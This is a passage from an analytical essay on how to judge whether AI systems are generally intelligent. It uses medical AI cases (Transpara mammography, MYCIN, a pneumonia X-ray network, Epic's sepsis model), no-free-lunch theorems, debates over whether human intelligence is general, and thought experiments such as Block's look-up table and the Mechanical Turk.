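The manufacturer sets the scale so that roughly a tenth of examinations get each score. In version 1.7.0, according to *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness*, the most suspicious finding determines the score, and a 10 means an elevated risk of cancer.

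Transpara fails the domain test because it can produce only this score and some marks on the images. If a mammogram showed a pacemaker, the software could not report it. If a technician loaded a chest X-ray, any resulting score would be meaningless. Version 1.7.1 doesn't even use the woman's earlier mammograms, as *Performance of an Artificial Intelligence Support System on Screening Mammography Cases* points out, although radiologists routinely compare new images with old ones.

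The mammogram system fails the task test because of how it was trained. Its developers trained the early version on about 180,000 normal and 9,000 abnormal mammograms, adjusting the networks until their ratings separated the two kinds. To make it look for pneumonia instead, engineers would have to collect and label chest X-rays and train it again.

Chatbots and the mammogram-reading system Transpara both begin with a fixed training target. Training a chatbot to predict text rewards a very wide range of skills, while training Transpara to separate normal from abnormal mammograms rewards only the skills that help with that task. Transpara also accepts only images, so users can't give it a new task in a prompt.

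### Narrow software in a large trial

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of a randomised trial of about 106,000 Swedish women. For half of them, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is standard. For the other half, AI software gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and marked suspicious spots for them. *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) identifies the software as Transpara 1.7.0.

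| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers that radiologists found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom they correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers that appeared after a clear screening, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Radiologists using AI found a larger share of cancers without raising more false alarms. They also had 44% less reading to do, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

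The benefit to patients is less certain than the first row suggests. After a clear screening, 82 women in the AI group and 93 in the other group turned out to have cancer, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Those counts and the percentages in the table imply that radiologists found about 338 cancers at screening with AI and 262 without it. That is 76 more, but only 11 fewer appeared later. Most of the extra cancers would probably not have been discovered before the next screening. Finding them early may have saved lives, but some may have been growing too slowly ever to do harm, and two years of follow-up isn't long enough to distinguish these cases.

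A system that fails both tests improved cancer detection and saved scarce specialists a lot of work. It worked alongside radiologists, who supplied the breadth it lacks. At least one radiologist read every mammogram and could compare it with earlier images or notice something other than cancer.

### MYCIN without the medicine

MYCIN, the expert system for bacterial infections, had two main parts, a set of rules about infectious disease and an inference engine that applied them. Its builders believed they could replace the rules without changing the engine. *Use of the MYCIN Inference Engine* describes how Bill van Melle began to test this in 1974 with fifteen rules for finding faults in a car horn, taken from a Pontiac service manual.

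The engine works backwards from the question. To find out what is wrong with the horn, it looks for rules that end in a diagnosis, then checks their conditions. One rule concludes that the horn's relay (an electrical switch) needs replacing if the horn is dead, the relay clicks, and a test lamp stays dark when connected to a certain wire. If another rule can establish a condition, the engine tries that rule first. Otherwise it asks the user. Nothing in this procedure is medical, although van Melle found traces of medicine in the code, such as the use of "organism" to mean "cause".

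The engine without the medical rules became EMYCIN, short for "Essential MYCIN". Van Melle's *A Domain-Independent Production-Rule System for Consultation Programs* (1979) reported that people had used it to build systems in several areas of medicine and one of engineering. The engineering system, SACON, advised engineers on setting up a program that simulates stress in structures such as aircraft wings. Bennett and Engelmore, in *Experience Using EMYCIN*, call SACON a major test of EMYCIN's domain-independence. EMYCIN needed no significant reprogramming, and the main traces of medicine they found were in the wording of questions and advice.

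EMYCIN's reasoning procedure was domain-independent, but the domain test requires useful outputs, and EMYCIN produces none without rules. For example, a sample program in the EMYCIN manual gives business advice using a single rule, which recommends "a large computer" to any company with a payroll problem and more than 1,000 employees. The program gave this advice to IBM, but it couldn't reach any conclusion about an inventory problem at Stanford because it had no rule about inventory.

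Adding rules makes EMYCIN useful but also narrow again. Someone could load the rules for horns, wings and infections together, but the result would resemble Kyambadde's computer, which does as many tasks as its owner has installed programs for.

Whether EMYCIN passes the task test depends on whether writing rules counts as teaching or as redesign. It resembles teaching because nobody had to change the engine, but an expert couldn't simply explain the subject to EMYCIN. For SACON, people had to work out how structural engineers reason and turn that into 170 formal rules, which took about four hours each on average. A smaller system for bleeding disorders took about three days, with a medical student as the expert. Bennett and Engelmore write that the expert could do only a small fraction of this work directly with the program. Since people did nearly all the work of understanding each new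 subject, EMYCIN seems to fail the task test. By contrast, a mechanic today could paste the same pages of the Pontiac manual into a chatbot unchanged.

### The same task in another hospital

Medical image networks often have a reusable core too. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) took a network already trained to classify everyday photographs and trained it further on chest X-rays. They wanted to know whether it would work in hospitals other than those that supplied the X-rays.

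They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. The table shows the results for a network trained on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH).

| New X-rays used for the test | AUC |
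|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana, which supplied no training images | 0.815 |

The network scored much higher on the combined X-rays from Mount Sinai and NIH than on those from Indiana, but it did no better within either hospital than it did in Indiana. The combined score of 0.931 was high because 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1% of those from NIH. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without looking at the lungs, would score 0.861. Zech and colleagues showed that networks can tell the two hospitals' X-rays apart more than 99.9% of the time, so this shortcut was available.

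They then tested for the shortcut directly by choosing training sets in which pneumonia was either equally common at both hospitals or ten times as common at one. The unequal sets improved the network's results on new X-rays from the same two hospitals, but not on those from Indiana. Networks trained at only one of the two hospitals also did worse at the other. They did not do significantly worse in Indiana, but the Indiana data included only 39 cases of pneumonia, too few to rule out a real drop.

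A sepsis alarm had similar trouble on a much larger scale. Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection that can make organs fail. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells hospital records software, released a model that warns staff about patients at risk, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined later outside tests and found an AUC of 0.65. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 for such tests, so at worst the alarm did no better than guessing.

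Epic released a second version in 2022, which engineers can retune using data from each hospital's past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on about 227,000 hospital visits in four American health systems, all of which had retuned it. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and it beat the original in all four. Wong and colleagues suggest that the original may have done badly partly because it used antibiotics as a warning sign, when doctors who order antibiotics usually suspect an infection already.

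Even after retuning, the alarm's accuracy varied between health systems. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the alarm had to go off at a score of 14 at the University of Michigan but 37 at Emory Healthcare. With thresholds set this way, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, depending on the health system, so most alarms were false.

A diagnostic model can perform worse as time passes, just as it can when it moves to a different hospital. *Assessment of a deep learning model for COVID-19 classification on chest radiographs* reports that a model's AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.67 on a larger and more recent set of X-rays.

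In all these cases, the domain and the task stayed the same, and only the patients, equipment or hospital practices changed. Neither test covers reliability under such changes. Machine learning researchers often call each source of data a separate "domain", and under that definition the domain test would cover it. But then a system that could only read chest X-rays could pass by working in a thousand hospitals. It seems clearer to treat reliability as a separate property, which a system may have or lack regardless of how general it is.

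### Can chatbots diagnose?

A chatbot can discuss any disease, but most research on chatbots' medical abilities hasn't involved the kind of work Transpara does. Wang, RW and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, reviewed 286 studies completed by July 2025. Of these, 93% examined general-purpose models and 92% looked only at text. The studies therefore provide little evidence of how well chatbots read scans, where their trouble with pictures would matter most.

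*ChatGPT in Public Cardiovascular Healthcare* (Mialarett, Bezerra and colleagues, 2026) compared ChatGPT's answers with doctors' records for 100 heart patients at a public clinic in Brazil. The researchers gave ChatGPT each patient's sex, age, risk factors and main complaint, and asked for one diagnosis, then for suitable examinations and laboratory tests. Cardiologists judged the answers.

| | Matched the record | Partly matched | Wrong |
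|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 43% | 15% | 42% |
| Examinations | 5% | 77% | 18% |
| Laboratory tests | 10% | 63% | 27% |

Mialarett and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT at times performed close to chance. That seems unlikely for the diagnoses, because someone naming heart conditions at random would match the record far less than 43% of the time. The study also measured how often ChatGPT agreed with the clinic's doctors, who had met the patients, rather than how often it was right. Those doctors had a limited budget, so ChatGPT could lose marks for suggesting a sensible test that the clinic couldn't offer.

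The main model was GPT-3.5, which dates from 2022, so the results are almost no guide to the best chatbots of late 2026. The researchers also gave the same cases to other products, including Gemini Pro, DeepSeek and ChatGPT Health. Between 31% and 40% of these products' diagnoses were at least partly correct, compared with 58% for GPT-3.5. It would be surprising if newer products were worse at medicine. The test allowed only one diagnosis and gave little information about each patient, so a reasonable alternative to the recorded diagnosis would count as an error.

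The Swedish trial was a much stronger test of a diagnostic system. It assigned women at random and followed them for two years to find out which had cancer, so it didn't have to use a doctor's first opinion as the right answer. A fair comparison of a chatbot with Transpara would need the same mammograms and follow-up.

### Approval for a stated use

Medical regulators judge whether the evidence supports a device's intended use, not how general the device is. The manufacturer states that use, including what the device is for, which patients it suits and who should operate it. Transpara has clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration and the CE mark required for sale in the European Union. Its stated use in the United States, according to *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool*, is interpreting screening mammograms. Adding a substantially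 different use generally requires new evidence and a new review.

This arrangement suits narrow systems, because one well-designed trial can cover most of what they do, but no trial could cover everything a chatbot might do in medicine. A company can still use a general model to build a product for one purpose, such as summarising heart scans, and seek approval for that purpose alone. The product would then be narrow in law, even if the model inside it could do far more.

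A general chatbot is harder to deal with when its developer doesn't offer it as a diagnostic tool, because people can still describe their symptoms to it. Its intended purpose is therefore a poor guide to how people use it.

New versions of both kinds of system can come out before a trial reports its results. The Swedish trial began enrolling women in April 2021 and published its final results in January 2026. It tested Transpara 1.7.0, but *Assessing the robustness of AI lesion risk scores at different exposure settings*, also from 2026, studies version 2.1.0. The problem is worse for chatbots. Leading developers released new models every month or two in late 2026, so a trial with two years of follow-up would report on a model that hardly anyone still used.

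### Narrow by choice

Some researchers think many systems should stay narrow. Meertens, Lee and Deroy (2026) argue in *Just aware enough* that systems for specific domains are easier to explain, monitor and regulate because their scope and performance standards are limited. They add that general systems can use a lot of energy even on narrow tasks, so a specialised system is often more efficient.

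The argument about monitoring is convincing. Transpara sorts examinations into three risk groups, and the manufacturer expects about 0.25 cancers per 1,000 examinations in the lowest group, 4 in the middle one and 167 in the highest. A clinic can compare these figures with its own. If it finds 3 cancers per 1,000 in the lowest group, something is wrong with the software, the equipment or how staff use them. A clinic using a chatbot that answers questions about everything from rashes to chemotherapy has no comparable figures to check.

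Such checks only help if hospitals carry them out. Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly adopt sepsis prediction tools without first testing them on their own patients. The first Epic alarm was very narrow software, yet hundreds of hospitals adopted it before outside tests showed how poorly it worked in many of them.

Whether a system can explain its output depends more on how it works than on how narrow it is. MYCIN could display the rules behind its advice, so a doctor could disagree with a particular rule. The pneumonia network was just as narrow, but its scores gave no sign that it might be responding to which hospital an image came from instead of to the lungs. Researchers needed separate experiments to find that out.

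A narrow system may also give bad advice because it has no information outside its subject. If a doctor told MYCIN that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, it would recommend two weeks of the antibiotic tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but cholera causes such severe diarrhoea that the patient would probably die long before the two weeks were up. The treatment would be safe only if the doctor also knew to replace the lost fluids.

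## Do human beings pass the tests?

An average adult can cook, drive and look after children, and can learn bookkeeping if a job requires it. On that evidence, people pass both tests, and most definitions of AGI use human intelligence as the model. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, thinks this is a mistake. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation, he argues, partly on mathematical grounds, that human intelligence is "not general at all". He says it consists of abilities that evolved because they helped us survive.

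### No free lunch

Suppose a lamp is either on or off each day. You watch it for two days and have to predict the third. One method always predicts that the lamp will stay as it was on day 2, and another always predicts that it will change. The lamp has eight possible histories over the three days.

| Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | "It will stay the same" | "It will change" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | On | Right | Wrong |
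| On | On | Off | Wrong | Right |
| On | Off | On | Wrong | Right |
| On | Off | Off | Right | Wrong |
| Off | On | On | Right | Wrong |
| Off | On | Off | Wrong | Right |
| Off | Off | On | Wrong | Right |
| Off | Off | Off | Right | Wrong |

Each method is right in four of the eight histories. So is any other method, because whatever happened on the first two days, on the third day the lamp is on in one of the two remaining histories and off in the other. This is a small case of a "no free lunch" theorem that David Wolpert published in 1996. Averaged over all possible yes-or-no problems, every method of learning gets half of the unseen cases right.

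Wolpert and Macready proved a similar result for search in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997). Suppose a walker in fog wants to find the highest point in a landscape and can measure the height only nearby. Averaged over every possible landscape, walking uphill works no better than walking downhill, because in most possible landscapes the heights of neighbouring points are unrelated, so a slope gives no clue about what lies beyond it. A method that beats random search on some landscapes must do worse than random search on the others. How well a method works therefore depends on how well it fits the problems it is used on.

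LeCun concludes that no intelligence can ever be completely general. Goldfeder and colleagues, who include LeCun, use the same theorem to reject any definition of AGI that covers every computable task. They add that a system with finite energy would have almost none for each task if it spread that energy over infinitely many.

### Real problems are not a random draw

The theorems rule out domain-independence in the strictest sense, but hardly anyone wants a machine that can predict a lamp whose behaviour follows no pattern. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, reply that real problems are very different from a random sample of all possible ones. Real lamps tend to stay on for a while or follow a timer, so a short program can describe what they do. Random data almost never allow this, because at most about 1 in 500,000 of all possible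 sequences of a given length can be shortened by 20 bits or more.

If real data mostly have simple patterns, one learner that prefers simple patterns can do well in many domains. Goldblum and colleagues tested this with tables of data on subjects such as flight delays. They turned each row into a small picture, with one pixel for each column, and gave the pictures to a type of network designed for photographs. The network did well even though the pictures had no spatial structure. They also found that untrained language models with random parameters tend to produce simple, repetitive sequences.

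Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, agrees that the theorems don't imply that all problems are equally likely. But he argues that showing that some problems are more likely than others doesn't by itself tell anyone which method to use. Suppose two scientists have the same list of learning methods and test each one on held-back data. The first picks the method that did best, and the second picks the one that did worst. Averaged over all possible problems, the second scientist does just as well. Our preference for the first scientist's approach depends on an assumption about the world that, according to Wolpert, nobody has managed to state mathematically.

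Goldblum and colleagues partly answer this by saying how the world is uneven (it favours simplicity) and measuring this in real data. That seems enough to explain how one learner can serve many domains, but it doesn't show that the human brain has the right preferences for all of them.

Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, show that all search methods perform equally well on average over a finite set of equally likely problems exactly when the set contains every shuffled version of each problem in it. If the set includes the Alps, for example, it must also include every landscape made by cutting the Alps into points and rearranging them. They think the sets of problems people face in practice are unlikely to meet this condition.

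### A scrambled optic nerve

One of LeCun's examples, quoted at length in *Human ≠ AGI* (Yampolskiy, 2020), is a shuffled problem of this kind. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. LeCun imagines cutting the optic nerve and inserting a device that reconnects the fibres in a random but fixed order. The brain still receives every signal, but neighbouring cells in the visual cortex now receive signals from points scattered across the whole scene. LeCun is sure that the person would never learn to see as well as other people, even if the operation were done in infancy.

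The scrambling destroys no information, so a computer could in principle work out the original order by finding which signals tend to change together. If LeCun is right, the brain can't do this well because its wiring relies on neighbouring signals coming from neighbouring points.

Nobody has tried the operation, and the experiment with flight delays is a reason for some caution, because a network designed for photographs learned from pictures with no spatial order. But those pictures had far fewer than a million pixels, and LeCun claims only that the person's sight would be worse. The example makes it plausible that human vision depends on a built-in assumption about the world, but it doesn't show that people can do only a few things.

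Yampolskiy also quotes experimental evidence that Chollet collected. People are fairly good at finding a short route through a set of points on a map. When researchers ask for the longest route through the same points, people do worse than a simple rule of always going to the farthest point not yet visited. Chollet adds that people can't really think in four dimensions or multiply ten-digit numbers in their heads.

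Some programs can do things that, as far as Yampolskiy knows, no unaided person could learn to do, such as estimating someone's age from a photograph of the retina or working out a password from the sound of typing. Yampolskiy calls an agent general only if it can learn anything that any other agent can learn, so one such ability is enough to disqualify humans.

By that definition, nothing that exists is general, and a person fails along with the mammogram reader. Yampolskiy accepts that an AGI in this sense would already be a superintelligence. But he also suggests that an AI could escape the no-free-lunch theorems by containing many algorithms and choosing among them. Wolpert's example of the two scientists shows that this wouldn't work, because a rule for choosing among methods is itself a method, so the theorems apply to it too.

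### Are people bad at chess?

LeCun's favourite evidence is that a $30 gadget can beat people at chess, which he says would be impossible if they had general intelligence. Goldfeder and colleagues make the same point about Magnus Carlsen, whom many people consider the greatest chess player of all time. He plays far better than other humans but far worse than an ordinary computer, so they conclude that he is good at chess only by human standards, and that humans are bad at it.

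LeCun's argument seems to confuse performance with generality, which Morris and colleagues separate. Losing to a machine at chess shows that people have limited skill at one task, but it doesn't show much about how many tasks they can do. Fast Company's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided?* (2025) reports that many researchers in AI and neuroscience answer LeCun in this way. The retina photographs are a better example of limited generality than chess, because people can't get a useful answer from them at all.

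The psychologist Alison Gopnik has a different reason for denying that general intelligence exists, "artificial or natural". In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, she argues that different problems need different abilities, some of which conflict. Young children's changeable minds help them learn quickly and flexibly but make them poor at long-term planning. Santa Fe Institute's *Transmission versus truth* (2025), which announces a lecture by Gopnik, extends this argument to the whole of life: children explore, adults gather resources, and older people care for others and pass on what they know.

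If Gopnik is right, no mind can have every ability at its maximum at once, but the two tests don't require that. An adult who learns Portuguese more slowly than a four-year-old can still learn it, and can also plan a pension.

### General or universal?

LeCun repeated his view on a podcast in December 2025, calling the concept of general intelligence "complete BS". Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* quotes much of the post.

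Legg and Hutter define universal intelligence across every computable environment. Hassabis concedes that any finite system has to specialise to some extent in the kind of problem it is learning. He considers a system general if its architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He thinks brains and large AI models both approximate Turing machines, which are idealised computers that can run any program.

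Goldfeder and colleagues answer that even if brains are roughly Turing machines, real people have limited memory, time and attention, and so can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. A simpler objection is that being able to run any program in theory is too weak a standard to separate people from ordinary computers. Given enough time and memory, an old laptop could also run any program, including one that learns, but nobody would call the laptop generally intelligent before someone had written that program.

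Hassabis's other argument is stronger. He finds it amazing that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess, science and the Boeing 747. Evolution can't have prepared anyone specifically to design aircraft. The range of things people learn has also grown much faster than brains could have evolved. The psychologist Gary Lupyan points out in Scientific American that schoolchildren now learn programming and calculus, which were out of reach for people a few hundred years ago. Under the redesign criterion, this is good evidence of task-independence, because the new abilities came from teaching and practice.

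LeCun could reply that people invent games and subjects that suit their own minds. He told the podcast that we are general only "in all of the problems that we can imagine". This is partly right, because any list of human achievements leaves out what humans never thought of attempting. But people can recognize some of their own limits. LeCun imagined the scrambled nerve, and people who couldn't tell a person's age from a retina built programs that could. Yampolskiy excludes such cases by considering only people without computers. That is reasonable for studying the brain, but if we let chatbots use software tools when we test them, we should let people use them too.

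### Replacing generality with adaptability

Goldfeder and colleagues would drop the word "general" and aim for what they call Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence. A system has this kind of intelligence if it can adapt to outperform humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. It doesn't need to have all these skills at once. Evaluators would measure how quickly it learns new ones.

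They expect specialised systems to do better in practice, because a system that concentrates its resources on one task should outperform one that divides them among many. One of their examples is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. They doubt that an AI that both predicted protein shapes and folded laundry could match a specialist at either task. But they accept that training on related tasks can help, and that some large models already send each question to a specialised part of the network. Such a system could still pass the domain test, because the test concerns the outputs of the whole system, not how its parts divide the work.

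Speed of learning is useful to measure, but evaluators would still have to choose which skills to time and how to weight them. Goldfeder and colleagues limit the tasks to those with "utility", but admit that they haven't defined it precisely.

Their proposal is also closer to the usual idea of AGI than their criticism suggests. A machine that could learn to outperform people at every human task would pass the learning version of the task test, and would exceed what most of the AGI definitions they reject require. LeCun says he has no doubt that machines will eventually be as intelligent as humans in all domains, and that he objects only to the word "general".

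### Does learning one skill help with others?

If human intelligence were general in a strong sense, practising one skill might make people better at many others. Psychologists have looked for this effect for over a century. In one experiment from *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function* (Thorndike and Woodworth, 1901), people practised estimating the areas of rectangles and learned the true area after each guess. They got better, but nearly all of them improved less on other shapes than on rectangles like the ones they had practised on. Thorndike and Woodworth concluded from their experiments that practice probably spreads only where two tasks share some elements. For instance, someone who learns that they guess too low on rectangles can correct for it on triangles too.

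Modern researchers distinguish near transfer, between closely related skills such as algebra and geometry, from far transfer, between skills with little in common, such as algebra and Chinese. Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, describe an analysis that combined 14 meta-analyses, each pooling the results of many studies, and covered 21,968 people. The table gives some of its results for far transfer, in standard deviations. A result of 0.12 would be about two points on an IQ scale.

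| Training | All studies | Better-controlled studies, corrected for publication bias |
|---|---|---|
| Working memory (adults) | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| Action video games (adults) | 0.08 | −0.01 |
| Music (children) | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| Chess (children) | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Exercise video games (older adults) | 0.15 | −0.02 |

In the better-controlled studies, the comparison group also did an engaging activity, so both groups could expect to benefit. Publication bias was a second problem, because studies that find an effect are more likely to be published. Once the researchers had allowed for differing expectations and publication bias, the average benefit on tasks unlike the trained ones (far transfer) was zero across all types of training. Training did improve performance on tasks similar to the trained ones (near transfer).

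The evidence on chess is thinner than the rest because only three groups of children had a suitable comparison group. Estimates of the benefits of chess have fallen as the methods have improved. *Your move*, a study of chess and mathematics scores, cites an earlier meta-analysis by Sala and Gobet that found a benefit of 0.34. *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (Sala and Gobet, 2017) reported that better-designed studies of chess, music and memory training tended to find smaller effects. *There is No Supporting Evidence for a Far Transfer* reaches a similar conclusion about general mental training for athletes.

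These findings count against the idea that the mind is like a muscle that any exercise will strengthen. But they don't show that people fail the task test, which requires being able to take up a new task without redesign. A chess player can learn Chinese even if chess doesn't help. Human generality may consist largely of the ability to learn many separate skills, each through its own practice.

Some widely useful skills also fall outside these studies. A person who learns to read can learn cookery, law or plumbing from books, because all three involve reading. This fits Thorndike and Woodworth's explanation, and it suggests that much of an educated adult's adaptability comes from a few skills that many tasks share. Most of the training programmes were also fairly short, so they can't show what ten years of schooling does.

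### Why test scores still rise together

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, the pattern that led Spearman to propose a general factor. This is consistent with practice transferring so little, because transfer is a change within one person and can't be inferred from correlations across different people.

Suppose three people score 40, 50 and 60 at chess, and each gets the same score in Spanish. The two sets of scores correlate perfectly. All three then take chess lessons, which raise each person's chess score by 20 points and leave their Spanish scores unchanged. Their chess scores are now 60, 70 and 80, which still correlate perfectly with their Spanish scores, even though nothing they learned in chess transferred to Spanish.

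Something other than practice, such as health, schooling, or whatever underlies the general factor, must have produced the original differences. Likewise, chess masters can be more intelligent than average without chess having made them so. *Your move* points out that intelligent people may be more likely to take up the game.

The absence of far transfer is therefore compatible with a general ability that affects how well people learn everything. It suggests only that practising one skill for a few weeks or months doesn't increase that ability.

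### General within the human range

If "any domain" and "any task" include every possible problem, people fail both tests, and so will every machine. Nothing can beat a coin toss over all eight histories of the lamp. Limiting the tests to problems with real patterns makes them possible to pass in principle, but people still fail, because retina photographs contain patterns that nobody can see.

People do much better if the tests cover only human activities, though no one could pass a test that required everything some human can do. Yampolskiy notes that only a tiny share of people can do leading research in quantum physics, and few of those could also compose a good symphony. Nearly everyone would pass a test that required only what most adults can learn, and that standard is presumably what people have in mind when they call human intelligence general.

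Goldfeder and colleagues object that this is circular, because it defines generality by what humans do and then uses humans as the model of it. They are right that passing such a test is no great achievement for a human, but a standard can be useful even if the thing that defines it passes automatically. A metal bar in Paris was once exactly one metre long by definition, and people could still use it to measure other things. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes a related argument, that humans are clear examples of general intelligence while a pocket calculator clearly lacks it.

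The circularity matters more when a machine's strengths are unlike ours. A system that could learn to read retinas, unscramble optic nerves and find the longest route through any set of points, but couldn't learn to cook or hold a conversation, would look narrow on tests based on human activities, just as humans would look narrow on tests written by such machines.

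## Would passing both tests be enough?

A machine that passed both tests on everything most adults can learn to do might still not be generally intelligent, because the tests concern only what a machine can produce, and general intelligence may not be the only way to produce it. The table shows how four machines would do on the tests. Most people wouldn't call any of them generally intelligent.

| Machine | Domain test, by subject | Task test, by coverage | Task test, by learning |
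|---|---|---|---|
| A computer loaded with many programs | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| A program that passes each request to the right specialist program | Pass | Pass | Fail, unless a specialist can learn |
| A giant look-up table | Pass | Pass | Seems to pass |
| The Mechanical Turk, a chess machine with a person inside | Pass | Pass | Pass |

### Four machines that seem to pass

The first machine is Kyambadde's own computer. It is a counterexample to the coverage version of the task test but not to the learning version, which it fails because somebody has to install a program for each new kind of job.

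The second machine needs less help from its user. Suppose a company connects a translation program, a chess program, a mammogram reader and several thousand others to a router, which forwards each request to the right one. Users would see a single, very versatile system. The router would have trouble with tasks that fall between specialists, such as translating a lease and pointing out the clauses that would surprise a foreign tenant. It would have to split the request, send the translation to a legal program, and give that program a description of what a foreign tenant is likely to expect. A router that could do this for any combination of jobs would be doing much of the reasoning itself. And if one of the specialists could learn any new task, the system would contain a general learner and would no longer be a counterexample.

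Evaluators also have to decide whether the specialists belong to the system, and specify whether they are testing the model alone or the model with its tools. A commenter on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) argues that nothing in nature separates one language model from another, or one user's conversation from the next, so there is no "it" to be intelligent. That seems too strong, since engineers can identify the parameters and software that produced an answer.

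The look-up table example goes back to the philosopher Ned Block, who argued in 1981 that holding a sensible conversation doesn't guarantee intelligence. He imagined a machine that stores every possible typed conversation up to some length, with a good reply beside each. The machine finds the conversation so far and prints the reply. In a 2026 comment on Daily Nous, the philosopher of physics Tim Maudlin argued that a large enough table could handle any task done through a keyboard, but that nobody would call the table at all intelligent, only the people who wrote it.

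The table even seems to learn. If a florist explained a private code for orders, the explanation would be part of the conversation so far, and the reply listed for that conversation would use the code correctly. Strictly, the table fails the learning version, because its makers must have prepared it for every task, but an evaluator who saw only its replies couldn't discover this.

Nobody could build such a table. With 26 letters and a space, there are about $10^{143}$ possible messages of 100 characters, while the observable universe contains roughly $10^{80}$ atoms. Maudlin accepts this but considers it irrelevant, since the example still shows, correctly, that good behaviour doesn't logically guarantee intelligence. Maudlin also claims that language models prove that an unintelligent system with generally good outputs can be much smaller than the universe, but this assumes that language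 models are unintelligent.

A system's size is also evidence of how it works. A table of the products of all pairs of whole numbers below 1,000 needs a million entries, while a short procedure for long multiplication gives the same answers. A system far smaller than a table of all the answers in its subject has to exploit regularities in that subject, which is a large part of what people mean by understanding it. A real machine that passed both tests would be far smaller than such a table, so it couldn't be just a look-up table, although it might have memorised a great deal.

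Wolfgang von Kempelen built the Mechanical Turk in 1770 to impress the Empress Maria Theresa of Austria. It was a mechanical man at a chessboard, operated by a chess master hiding inside. It could play experienced opponents, catch them cheating, and move a knight so that it visited every square exactly once. It also used a board of letters to answer questions in English, French and German about its age and whether it was married.

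The Turk passes even the learning version of the task test, because the person inside could learn new tasks. That result would be correct for the cabinet and its occupant together, since the occupant had general intelligence. It would be wrong only if someone attributed that intelligence to the clockwork. The Turk therefore shows that the tests can't identify where an ability comes from, while the look-up table shows that something with no general intelligence at all might produce good results.

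### Competence of one's own

Kyambadde looks for the missing conditions by imagining Johnny, a student who knows no algebra but passes a multiple-choice algebra exam. Johnny does it in three ways:

- **By guessing without reading the questions.** Johnny's answers have nothing to do with the problems. An intelligent answer has to depend on the relevant information.
- **By choosing whichever answer letter appears first in the question.** This works only because the examiner has hidden the answers that way as a private joke. An intelligent method has to deserve the credit for its success, work on other problems in the subject, and adapt when the context changes.
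- **By using a hidden camera and an earpiece.** Johnny's friend Sandy sees the questions, works out the answers and dictates them. The method is sound, but it is Sandy's. An intelligent system has to produce its answers itself.

According to Kyambadde, the Turk meets the first two conditions and fails the third. Hiding the chess master in another room would make no difference, and neither would replacing him with a programmer who foresaw every situation and wrote a response to each. Someone would have to write the look-up table in the same way.

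The third condition needs some care, since nearly everyone learns algebra from somebody else. A student whom Sandy taught last year deserves credit for the answers and Johnny doesn't, because the student can keep solving problems without Sandy. Evaluators could check for this by removing the helper and then changing the problem.

Kyambadde similarly repairs the idea of generality by requiring a system to acquire its competence for itself. DeepMind's MuZero is a hard case for this requirement because it taught itself Go, chess, shogi and 57 Atari video games. Kyambadde objects that these games are simple and two-dimensional, and that MuZero simplifies them further by turning each screen into a compact internal summary. Kyambadde also argues that MuZero couldn't transfer what it had learned to a slightly more complex environment. The evidence offered is that developers of programs for the more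 complicated games *StarCraft* and *Dota 2* had to specialise them and give them information directly from the game's software.

The objection about simple games fails if Go and *Ms. Pac-Man* count as different domains. Kyambadde's final definition weakens the objection further, because it requires general intelligence only within a system's "native environment", the kind of environment that suits its design or adaptations. Two-dimensional games could be MuZero's native environment, as everyday human life is ours. Kyambadde can exclude MuZero only by saying that this environment contains too few domains, but the repair was supposed to make counting domains unnecessary.

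The argument from transfer is better. MuZero started from scratch on each game, so nothing it learned from chess could help it with Go. That holds whether we count its 60 games as one domain or 60. The evidence from *StarCraft* and *Dota 2* adds little, because different programs played those games and MuZero might have done better.

Even so, the same learning procedure worked 60 times. "MuZero" can mean that procedure, which is a fairly general learner, or one of the trained players, which plays one game. This ambiguity doesn't arise for a person, who can learn chess, then Go, and still remember how to play chess.

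### Judging machines as we judge people

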